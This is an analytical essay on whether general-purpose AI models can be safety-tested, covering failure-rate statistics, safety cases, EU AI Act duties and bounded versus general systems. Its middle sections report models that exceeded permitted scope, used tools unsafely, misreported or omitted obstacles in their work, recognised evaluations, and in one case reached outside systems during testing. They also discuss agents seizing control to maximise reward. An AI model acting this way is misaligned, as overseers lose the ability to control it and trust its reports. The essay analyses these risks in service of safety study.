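Suppose testers give a model 3,000 tasks chosen at random from one kind of use, and it fails none. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the "rule of three" because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

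The result applies only to conditions like those the testers sampled. Suppose that 5% of real use is of some other kind, and that the model might fail every time in that 5%. The highest failure rate consistent with the tests is then:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%

The limit has risen about fiftyfold, and more trials of the same kind would hardly lower it. After three million successes, the first term would be almost zero, but the total would still be 5%. To lower the total, testers must sample the missing conditions or someone must prevent the model from being used in them. A defined scope makes both possible. For example, a call centre that buys a Danish speech recogniser can collect recordings of its own calls and refuse to connect the program to anything else.

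The 5.1% is a worst case, because a model that does well on familiar tasks will rarely fail at everything else. But testers need some evidence about the other tasks before claiming a lower figure.

Developers of general models can partly address this problem once a model is on the market by testing it on a random sample of users' requests, without having to list its tasks in advance. For a popular chatbot, this may be a better sample than most makers of bounded systems ever get. But it reflects past use, and use changes quickly, as OpenAI found in its study of ChatGPT. Developers also learn little from a random sample about people who are trying to make a model misbehave, because those people choose their requests for that purpose.

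Even a reliable failure rate can be hard to interpret without knowing what the system is used for. A model that answers ten million requests a day and fails at 0.1% of them fails 10,000 times a day. Few people will mind if those failures are wrong release dates for films, but the same number of wrong drug doses would be a disaster, and a single average doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Processors, medicines and people

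People already trust some things that have no fixed use, or that are used for purposes other than their stated one. Computer processors are the best example, because their makers can check every instruction against an exact specification without knowing which programs they will run.

Trials alone are not enough even here. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium chip sometimes got division wrong. Intel estimated that the fault would show up about once in nine billion random divisions. By the rule of three, ruling out a fault that rare would have taken about 27 billion correct random divisions. The fault cost Intel $475 million. Chip designers have since made more use of formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a design gives the specified result for every possible input. In 2009 researchers in Australia published such a proof for seL4, the core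 of an operating system.

These proofs show that engineers can verify a system with no fixed use if they have a specification that holds for every use. Division, for example, means the same thing in payroll software as in a game. A good answer from a language model has no such fixed definition. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave, but these are written in ordinary language and take judgement to apply, so nobody can prove that a model conforms to them. A proof that the chips multiply a model's numbers correctly would not show whether its medical advice is sound.

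A verified processor does not count as safe in itself either. Khlaaf insists that safety is about harm to people and their surroundings, including harm from a system that does exactly what its makers intended. The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with this by letting a supplier develop a general component as a "safety element out of context". The supplier states its assumptions about the component's use, and the car maker has to check that they hold in the actual car. A model developer could do something similar, but it would first have to find assumptions under which the model's behaviour was predictable.

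Medicines are one example of use spreading beyond testing. Regulators approve a drug for a stated condition, and in many countries doctors may then prescribe it "off-label" for others. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of the prescriptions they studied from American office-based doctors were off-label, and that most of those had little or no scientific support. The practice is tolerable partly because some of the evidence still applies. A dose that doesn't damage the livers of patients with epilepsy probably won't damage those of patients with migraine.

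Safety in one use sometimes doesn't carry over to another. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as an unusually safe sedative, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. More than 10,000 children were born with severe defects. Doctors now prescribe the same drug for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer, with strict precautions against pregnancy because its safety depends on who takes it.

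A defender of general models could reasonably ask for the same latitude that off-label prescribing gets, but an off-label drug has already passed trials for at least one use, and a trained doctor decides on the new use and is accountable for it. A person who asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine has no such intermediary. Researchers also know much less about which test results carry over between uses of a model than pharmacologists know about which carry over between uses of a drug.

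The closest comparison with AGI is a person, since people are general too and nobody tests them exhaustively. A learner who passes a driving test of less than an hour may then drive all over the country for decades. Medical exams cover a small fraction of what students will meet in practice. An advocate of AGI might ask why society should demand more testing of a machine than it accepts for people.

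Exams are a better guide to people than to AI models, partly because examiners have generations of experience of what a pass predicts in people. A learner driver who can reverse round a corner and anticipate hazards can nearly always cope with streets that weren't on the test. An AI model's abilities don't go together in the same way, so its exam result is a weaker guide to how it will handle untested tasks. A thousand copies of one model may also make the same mistake at the same time, whereas a thousand newly qualified doctors will make different ones.

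Licences are also narrower than the comparison suggests. A surgeon's licence doesn't permit her to fly a plane, and she spent years operating under supervision before she worked alone. AI developers can take the same gradual approach. They can give a model a few tasks under close supervision, allow it more freedom as evidence accumulates, and withdraw that freedom later. The model would receive a series of limited permissions without ever being certified for everything.

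### Testing for named dangers

AI companies mostly test their leading models for particular dangers, whatever customers use the models for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the practice to METR's own 2023 proposal and lists twelve companies' policies. Developers typically run the tests during training and before and after release, and the policies set conditions for halting work if safeguards are inadequate.

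OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

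A developer can test a model for a dangerous ability without knowing what the model is for. Whether it can break into a well-protected network has a definite answer, which doesn't depend on whether customers use it for accounting or poetry. In this respect, a dangerous ability is more like a resistor's rating, which can be tested without knowing where the resistor will be used, than like a finished product's performance. Gebru and Torres's statement that "one cannot design appropriate tests" is too strong if it covers tests of this kind.

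Tests for a list of dangerous abilities also have gaps. One convincing success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't ask in the right way or supply the right tools. The tests cover only the dangers on the list, and they measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. One model might know how to attack a network but refuse every request to do so, while another might have modest abilities and use them without permission.

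*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that sets out the reasons and evidence for thinking a system safe enough "in a given operational context". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which draws on older safety-critical industries, also ties a safety case to a given context. By either definition, a developer can't write a safety case for a model in general. The developer has to say where the model will run, who will have access and what it may do.

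For a given danger, a developer could argue that the model isn't able to cause it, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model wouldn't attempt it. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it fails once the model is capable enough to cause the danger. The developer then has to rely on the other two. Engineers can at least specify safeguards. For example, a rule that a model may not send anything outside a certain network means the same thing whatever task the model is doing, so testers can directly try to get around it.

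In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers produce safety cases before continuing any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Training runs are a promising place to start because even a general model has definite operating conditions during training: one company's computers, a known set of tools and a known group of staff.

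The conditions become less controlled as the model moves towards customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes different protections for each stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. When its own staff use them, it tests their alignment (whether they act as people intend) and monitors them closely. After release, it also has to protect against large-scale misuse. Gebru worries most about this last stage, when the developer has the least control.

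### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided against it. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, in internal tests the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

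Here a company tested a model with no fixed use, found a fault and kept the model off the market, presumably at some cost. The fault was also a general one, since a model can exceed the limits its user has set in almost any task, from booking a flight to repairing a database. The user sets the scope each time, and the developer tests whether the model stays within it. If models came to do this very reliably, users could limit a general system themselves.

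The limits conflict with customers' desire for a model that keeps working when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it remains hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An obstacle may be a software fault that the user wants the model to work around, or a restriction that somebody imposed deliberately. Telling them apart takes knowledge of the particular workplace, and a general test can include only a sample of workplaces.

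Critics can also point to the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's own safety document, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, said that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of concerns about honest reporting. It may have judged the problem smaller this time, and the new model may have been much better than GPT-6.1 at staying within scope. But OpenAI ran the tests and decided what counted as a pass, so people outside the company largely have to trust its judgement.

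The episode is good evidence that tests can catch faults in a general model, but much weaker evidence that a model which passes is safe. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about ordinary programs, and it holds for all testing, but a defined scope limits how much remains untested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of real use and that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

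That statement followed another case, in which OpenAI's existing tests had missed unwanted behaviour that appeared during limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, strengthened its monitoring and then restored limited access. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

This resembles a doctor's probation, and it is a reasonable way to learn about a system that nobody can fully specify, but it works only if the first failures are small enough to survive. Engineers, by contrast, try to find a bridge's faults before anyone drives across it.

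### When a model recognises a test

A tested component usually behaves the same way in the laboratory as in use, but testers can no longer assume this of language models. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) says that some models can tell an evaluation from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and alter their behaviour accordingly.

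*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports training simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for every model would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal states therefore contain some information about whether a prompt is a test, though the classifiers could be far from perfect.

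A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats as separate questions whether a model detects a test, whether detection changes its safety behaviour, and whether it is responding only to the prompt's format, such as the layout of a multiple-choice question. The study concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

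The possible damage is easy to calculate. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that the tests it doesn't recognise resemble real use. Only the unrecognised tests are then evidence about real use. If the model passes all 3,000, the testers can draw these conclusions with 95% confidence:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that count as evidence | Highest failure rate still possible in real use |
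|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% |
| All | 0 | 100% |

Testers can still learn something when a model recognises most tests, if they know roughly how many it misses. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measures how reliably a given model spots tests and how easy a given test is to spot, so developers could replace the most obvious ones. However, OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi takes this to mean that similar scores on the alignment tests should now reassure people less.

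*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

A clear scope would not solve this problem. A car has an obvious purpose and the emissions test had an exact standard, yet in 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, and monitoring a model in real use is a similar remedy. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, while a model may come to treat tests differently without anyone intending it.

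### Agents that nobody can test safely

For some future systems, monitoring real use might come too late. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), the *Science* article that Bengio co-wrote, argues that certain advanced "long-term planning agents" can't be tested in a way that is both safe and informative. These agents choose plans according to how well each is expected to serve a goal over a long period.

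Suppose developers train such an agent to get as much reward as possible, and they control the reward. If the agent is capable enough, it could secure more reward by taking control from them than by doing what they ask. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, describes the difficulty of testing whether it would do so. A test that offers the agent a real chance to escape may itself cause the disaster, but an able agent may recognise that a fake chance is fake.

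Cohen explained the second half of the dilemma on a podcast from the Center for AI Policy. An agent that realises it is being tested, and that it will be deployed only if it passes, has a strong reason to behave as its developers want. He added that fake opportunities could work well for years, across hundreds of papers, on agents that didn't recognise them as fake. Those results would not be evidence of how the first agent to recognise them would behave.

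He and his colleagues conclude that governments should not let anyone build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should tightly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the rule if researchers found a way to show that such an agent was safe. He thinks some long-term planning agents could be "magnificent", but nobody yet knows how to make one.

Gebru reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. She says that testers don't know what to test, because nobody has stated what the system is for. Cohen and his colleagues know what they want to test, which is whether the agent would escape human control, but the agent's abilities prevent them from finding out.

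Gebru's and Cohen's arguments therefore cover different machines. An agent whose only job is to maximise one pension fund's returns over thirty years has a purpose and a beneficiary, and its owners could write a detailed specification for it, but it might still be a long-term planning agent of the sort Cohen fears. A chatbot that answers single questions on any subject makes no long-term plans, so Cohen has little reason to ban it, but Gebru objects to it because it has no scope.

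The argument in *Science* depends on the agent pursuing reward very competently. When Cohen spoke to the podcast, he considered chatbots only weak examples of such an agent because their abilities came mainly from imitating human writing. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning and built models that work alone for long periods, so his argument applies better to current systems than to those chatbots. Studies of evaluation awareness support his point that models can recognise tests, but they don't establish that a model has passed one as part of a long-term plan to escape.

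Someone who disagrees with Cohen could propose giving an agent a real chance to exceed its authority in a way that would do little damage. This would catch an impulsive agent but might miss one that waits for a better opportunity. Developers might also examine an agent's internal activity, as the study of six models did, for signs that it is treating a situation as a test. Reliable readings would weaken the dilemma considerably, but a score of 0.7 is far from reliable.

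The first half of the dilemma no longer looks hypothetical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company isolated its models more strictly and tightened their network access and permissions after one in testing reached outside systems. The incident shows that a developer can't assume a test will stay within its own systems, though the damage was too limited to show that safe tests are impossible.

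### How European law divides the problem

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models and their uses separately. For AI systems, the Act relies on an "intended purpose", the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions. This is close to an operational design domain. If the intended purpose is on a list of high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits, the provider must manage the risks and test the system against measures suited to that purpose. It must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

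Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* applies the operational design domain, a concept from automated driving, to the Act's seven requirements for high-risk systems.

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the Act gives its provider other duties. The provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, try to provoke failures, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company plans to comply. It covers models that OpenAI has released. For the risk that a model evades oversight, it also covers some models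 that OpenAI uses only internally.

| | AI system with a high-risk purpose | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider examines | One intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse | Dangers that could arise across many uses |
| What a good result supports | A claim about that use | A claim about those dangers |
| What it leaves open | Other uses | Whether the model is good enough for any particular job |

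The second column exists partly because critics of general-purpose AI asked for something like it. In 2022 governments considered a version of the law that would have exempted makers of general-purpose systems from high-risk duties if their instructions excluded all high-risk uses. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, Gebru and other researchers published a brief against leaving general-purpose AI out of the law. They argued that developers make data and design decisions that later users can't undo, and that no company should be able to escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. They also warned against narrow evaluation methods that would become a box-ticking exercise.

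The brief is compatible with Gebru's view that such models will never be safe, because a regulator can require tests without treating a pass as proof of safety. The brief also clarifies that instructions forbidding medical use don't limit a system's scope, in her sense, if it still answers medical questions.

The Act still allows for that sort of product. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants takes on a provider's duties for the new purpose. That rule is sensible when a business makes the change, but millions of people use chatbots directly, for purposes they never tell anyone about. A chatbot sold for general assistance need not have a high-risk purpose, even if some users ask it whether to stop taking their medication. If the model is powerful enough, its developer has to look for systemic risks, but bad advice to one person will rarely count as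 one.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches such as failing to look for systemic dangers in a model. The duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, follow Khlaaf's approach of assessing one use at a time. They have not yet taken effect, so regulators can't yet use them to make a company show that its hiring software works.

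## Would bounded systems serve the same purposes better?

A developer who can't test one general model for every use could instead build a separate system for each job and test it against a stated scope. If such systems could do everything people want AGI for, AGI would have no purpose of its own, even though intelligence helps with most goals. Otherwise, giving up AGI would mean losing something people want.

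### What made AlphaFold work

AlphaFold is the best-known bounded system to have changed a science. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists often needed months or years of laboratory work to find one shape. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 known shapes. In 2020 it entered AlphaFold in a contest to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and many of the predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

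Biologists had done much of the preparation for AlphaFold by setting a precise question, building a large public collection of correct answers, and running a contest since 1994 with an agreed way to score predictions. AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to each part of a predicted protein shape, so biologists know which parts to check.

Few of the goals that people name for AGI are as well defined as predicting protein structures, the problem AlphaFold addresses. Researchers who want a better treatment for depression often don't know which protein, if any, a drug should act on. AlphaFold can help once they have chosen one, but they have to weigh genetics, patient records and the results of failed trials to make that choice. AlphaFold is therefore strong evidence that bounded systems can solve well-defined problems, but not that people can define every problem that well.

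### Tools for small languages

Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, builds speech tools to help revive the Māori language. Gebru told the AI Now Institute that people are excited to contribute recordings. When an American company asked to license the data, Te Hiku refused because everything it does has to serve Māori people first.

That reason would hold even if a general model transcribed Māori more accurately. Part of Te Hiku's purpose is to decide who may use the recordings, and a more accurate model from California would not serve that purpose. Gebru gives no accuracy figures, so her example shows why a community might want its own tool but does not show that the tool performs better.

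Small groups also have trouble staying in business. Gebru works with Lesan, which covers Ethiopian languages, and Ghana NLP, which covers Ghanaian ones. When Meta announced a model for translating 200 languages, 55 of them African, some potential investors told such groups to close, and customers told them to come back when they covered more languages. Gebru says this pushes a group that knows one country well to claim it can serve all of Africa.

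She proposes that the groups form a federation. Each would keep working on its own languages with carefully chosen data, and they would share data among themselves. A customer who needed both Ghanaian and Ethiopian languages could use one interface. This would meet the demand for coverage, but the groups would have to agree on prices, quality and who is responsible for mistakes, whereas a single company can decide these alone. They would also have to deal with mixed speech. As *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out, people in most of the world switch languages within an utterance, so a recogniser that handled only one of them would often fail.

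### What happened with Whisper

Gebru blames Whisper's invented passages on OpenAI's decision to build one model for many jobs. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how common these passages were. In April and May 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short clips through Whisper, totaling nearly 40 hours, from interviews with 437 people. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The team looked for transcripts that differed between runs and contained more words than the person had spoken, then checked those by hand.

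One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript continued with softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second with sticks dipped in egg wash. Koenecke and colleagues confirmed inventions in 187 clips, or 1.4%, and judged 38% of the invented passages harmful, for example because they added violence or a false medical condition. The rate of inventions was 1.7% for people with aphasia, who paused more, and 1.2% for the others. The method missed any invention that was the same in both transcripts, so the true rate was probably higher.

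When the researchers retested the 187 clips in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. They found none in transcripts of the same clips by Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But the comparison was biased against Whisper because it used only clips on which Whisper had already failed. A fair test would have searched every system's transcripts of all 13,140 clips for invented text.

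Later researchers have used recordings without speech, for which any transcribed text is an error. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper's large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.88% on a different set in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). These rates are not comparable with the earlier 1.4%, which came from recordings of people talking.

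Recognisers from other companies now have the same fault. According to *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three of them produced text for between 25% and 29% of recordings that contained only noise. Their task is well defined, so the lack of a defined task can't be the whole explanation. A more likely cause is that Whisper, like a chatbot, writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Such a system can produce plausible text when nobody is speaking. Gebru may well be right that older recognisers rarely did this, but a developer could introduce the fault into a recogniser for a single language.

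The defined task did help researchers measure and reduce the fault. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a change that removed more than 80% of the inventions on speechless audio without making speech transcription less accurate. Aparin and colleagues cut the rate of inventions from 86.88% to 27.33% with a small loss of accuracy. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* notes that developers have trained other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, so fixing Whisper matters for those systems too. They don't necessarily inherit the fault in full, though. According to *Calm-Whisper*, one of them, Distil-Whisper, invents less than Whisper on long recordings.

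Comparisons of ordinary accuracy don't consistently favour either kind of system. In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024), the researchers' own recogniser got 24.5% of words wrong for speakers with aphasia, against 38.4% for Whisper. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) covers people whose condition makes their speech unclear. For mild cases, the general model GPT-4o got 0.87% of words wrong, against 1.64% for Whisper and 1.70% for AssemblyAI's dedicated recogniser. For severe cases, Whisper and AssemblyAI's recogniser each got more than half the words wrong.

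### General models overtake specialised ones

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model for finance. Later that year, researchers at Queen's University and J.P. Morgan compared it with GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model. On a test of questions about company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT about 43%. About half of BloombergGPT's training text came from general sources, so it was not purely specialised.

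Translation followed a similar course. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025), a summary of the field's main annual contest, reports that general language models beat Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex on every task. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) explains that professional annotators judged the translations, working from whole documents instead of single sentences. Context matters more in a long document, so this method may have favoured models with a broad command of language.

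A newer specialised translator has caught up with some general models. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent, describes a model for 102 languages that scored 88.5 out of 100 on average. The general model Qwen3.8-Max scored 88.0 when it answered immediately. General models did better when they reasoned before answering, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.1. Tencent ran the comparison itself and used AI models as judges. One of the judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also received the highest score, 94.1, in its reasoning mode. When a different AI judge marked the translations, Claude Opus 5.5 came first.

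*Hy-MT3* also shows that a bounded system can perform much worse outside its scope. Tencent's previous model covered 38 languages. It scored about 90 when translating between Chinese and a set of major languages, but only 64 when translating between Chinese and 64 languages it didn't cover. The new model, which Tencent extended to cover those languages, scored 91.5 on them. A bounded system can therefore be extended to meet new needs, but somebody has to notice the need and pay for the work.

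### The dispute in medicine

Doctors are a good test case because many of them use both kinds of system. OpenEvidence is a language model trained on medical literature. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked 149 American doctors to compare its answers with those of three general models, without telling them which model wrote which answer. On accuracy, the doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in about 15%, and rated the two about equal in the rest. OpenEvidence also beat Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

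Another 2026 study, from the New York hospital system NYU Langone, found the opposite. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that AI judges marked the answers to 500 benchmark questions, and 12 doctors marked the answers to 100 questions based on real queries. The general models did better than OpenEvidence and another specialised tool. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had wanted its technology for a product of their own. The lead researcher stood by the study and said that they had disclosed their interests properly.

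Neither study is fully independent of its result. OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions for Feng and colleagues' study and sent out the survey. Only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted completed the evaluation. Feng and colleagues note that the NYU questions came from an institution's version of ChatGPT. Each kind of system therefore won on questions that doctors had chosen to ask it. Doctors may already know which tool suits which question. One doctor told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model.

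Feng and colleagues partly addressed this by adding questions from an independent benchmark. OpenEvidence still led on those questions, but its accuracy margin (the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost) fell from 24.7 to 14.1 percentage points. Nobody has shown that either kind of system improves patients' health.

### Specialised systems built from general ones

These contests are hard to interpret because many specialised systems start as general models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes Doctorina, a clinical product in which separate components question the patient, handle attachments and write the final recommendation. Each component with a language model uses one of OpenAI's general models, so Doctorina's developers did not have to train a language model from scratch.

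*Medmarks* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison between models adapted for medicine and the general models they started from, and finds that the adapted models do better on most of the datasets. *LiveMedBench* (2026) finds that the best general models beat the best medical ones, with GPT-5.2 scoring highest at 39.2%. These results are compatible, because a small model can improve with medical training and still lose to a much larger one. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* warns that differences in size and generation prevent such comparisons from showing whether specialisation works.

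Results in mathematics are similar. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They reached the silver-medal standard after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, a version of Gemini, the company's general model, worked from the problems in ordinary language and reached the gold standard within the contest's time limit. DeepMind had given that version extra training on mathematical solutions, so the result favours a general model with specialised training over a general model or a specialised system alone.

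The credibility of claims like Altman's about AI and the hardest problems in mathematics depends on what others have checked. A small program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, though people still have to confirm that it proves the theorem they meant. A proof in ordinary prose needs expert readers, who may take months. In biology, a model's idea for a drug or an enzyme remains a hypothesis until a laboratory tests it. A confirmed success would support broad training as a route to discoveries, but it would not show that the same system also had to be good at tax law or able to act without supervision.

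### Cost and energy

The clearest advantage of bounded systems is that they use less energy to run. In *Power Hungry Processing* (2024), Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell measured the energy that 88 AI models used on ten kinds of task. General models that generate text or images used far more energy than models trained for the specific task, sometimes by orders of magnitude, and model size did not explain all of the difference. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since made both kinds more efficient.

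More recent results support the same conclusion. According to *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's translator beat some models that used more than 30 times as much computing. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that the most computationally demanding model in its comparison used 500 times as much computing as a small medical model, though larger models often performed better. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* found that a model trained on an online hospital's own data sorted patients' requests better than a general model about 70 times its size. The general model had no such training, which the researchers acknowledge made the comparison unequal.

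Gebru gives a different kind of cost comparison, citing DAIR's calculation that a one-time investment of $400,000 in its own computers would replace cloud services costing almost $2 million a year. The saving is a good reason for small groups to pool their equipment, but it comes from owning computers instead of renting them, and a group could run a general model on either.

A bounded system also costs money to build. Suppose a firm can use a general model for 3 cents a task, or spend $300,000 on a bounded system that costs 0.1 cents a task. The bounded system saves 2.9 cents each time, so it pays for itself after:

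$300,000 ÷ $0.029 ≈ 10.3 million tasks

A bank that processes millions of payments might recover the cost of a bounded system in months, but a village council with forty planning applications a year never would. Cost favours bounded systems for common tasks and general ones for rare tasks. Cost also helps explain why investors lose interest in small languages once a large company offers a model that covers them.

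### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed Comprehensive AI Services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as a way to get the benefits of AGI without its dangers. Many systems would each perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might design a bridge, while a second checked the design and a third estimated the cost. For a new kind of task, people would use AI-development services to build another service. Together the services could do whatever an AGI could, but no single system would pursue its own goals across all of them.

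Gebru's federation would have the same structure on a small scale, with a single interface and many specialists behind it. Doctorina has this structure too, but each of its specialists can do much more than its job requires. Drexler mainly limits the task and resources a service gets, not what it knows. If a service contains a general model, those limits therefore depend on how well the surrounding software enforces them.

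The main objection is that companies would join the services together. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that can act for themselves are faster and can learn more by choosing what to try. A shop whose AI sets prices, orders stock and answers customers could react within seconds, while a rival with three separate services would have to wait for a manager to connect their results. Competition would push the rival to remove the manager and connect the services directly. Together, they might then behave much like the single agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

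### Leaving out one of three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines AGI by three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (a broad and adaptable range) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks the greatest danger comes from joining all three at or above the highest human level. AlphaFold is highly intelligent and a self-driving car is autonomous, but both are narrow. He calls systems that avoid the full combination "Tool AI", provided that people can control them. He would prevent the full combination by law and regulate AI in tiers.

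| Tier | Which systems belong to it | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | Depend on the risk and the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | A safety case and independent audits, approved by national authorities |
| 3 | Strong in all three | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus further safeguards such as an off switch nobody can remove |
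| 4 | Any system above a cap on computing | None would suffice until countries agree to lift the cap |

The cap would be 10^27 calculations for training or 10^20 per second in use. Aguirre would enforce it partly through the few companies that make advanced chips. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would also be liable for any harm those systems did, even if the developers had taken reasonable care. They could avoid this stricter liability by showing, for example, that a system was weak, narrow or passive.

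These limits restrict what a system can do, but passivity is hard to preserve. A user can take a model that only answers questions, connect it to software that carries out its answers, and send the results back as the next question. Aguirre addresses this by requiring a passive system to stay passive "even under modest modification", which leaves regulators to decide what counts as modest. The computing cap has a similar weakness, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. He would let an international agency lower the cap in response.

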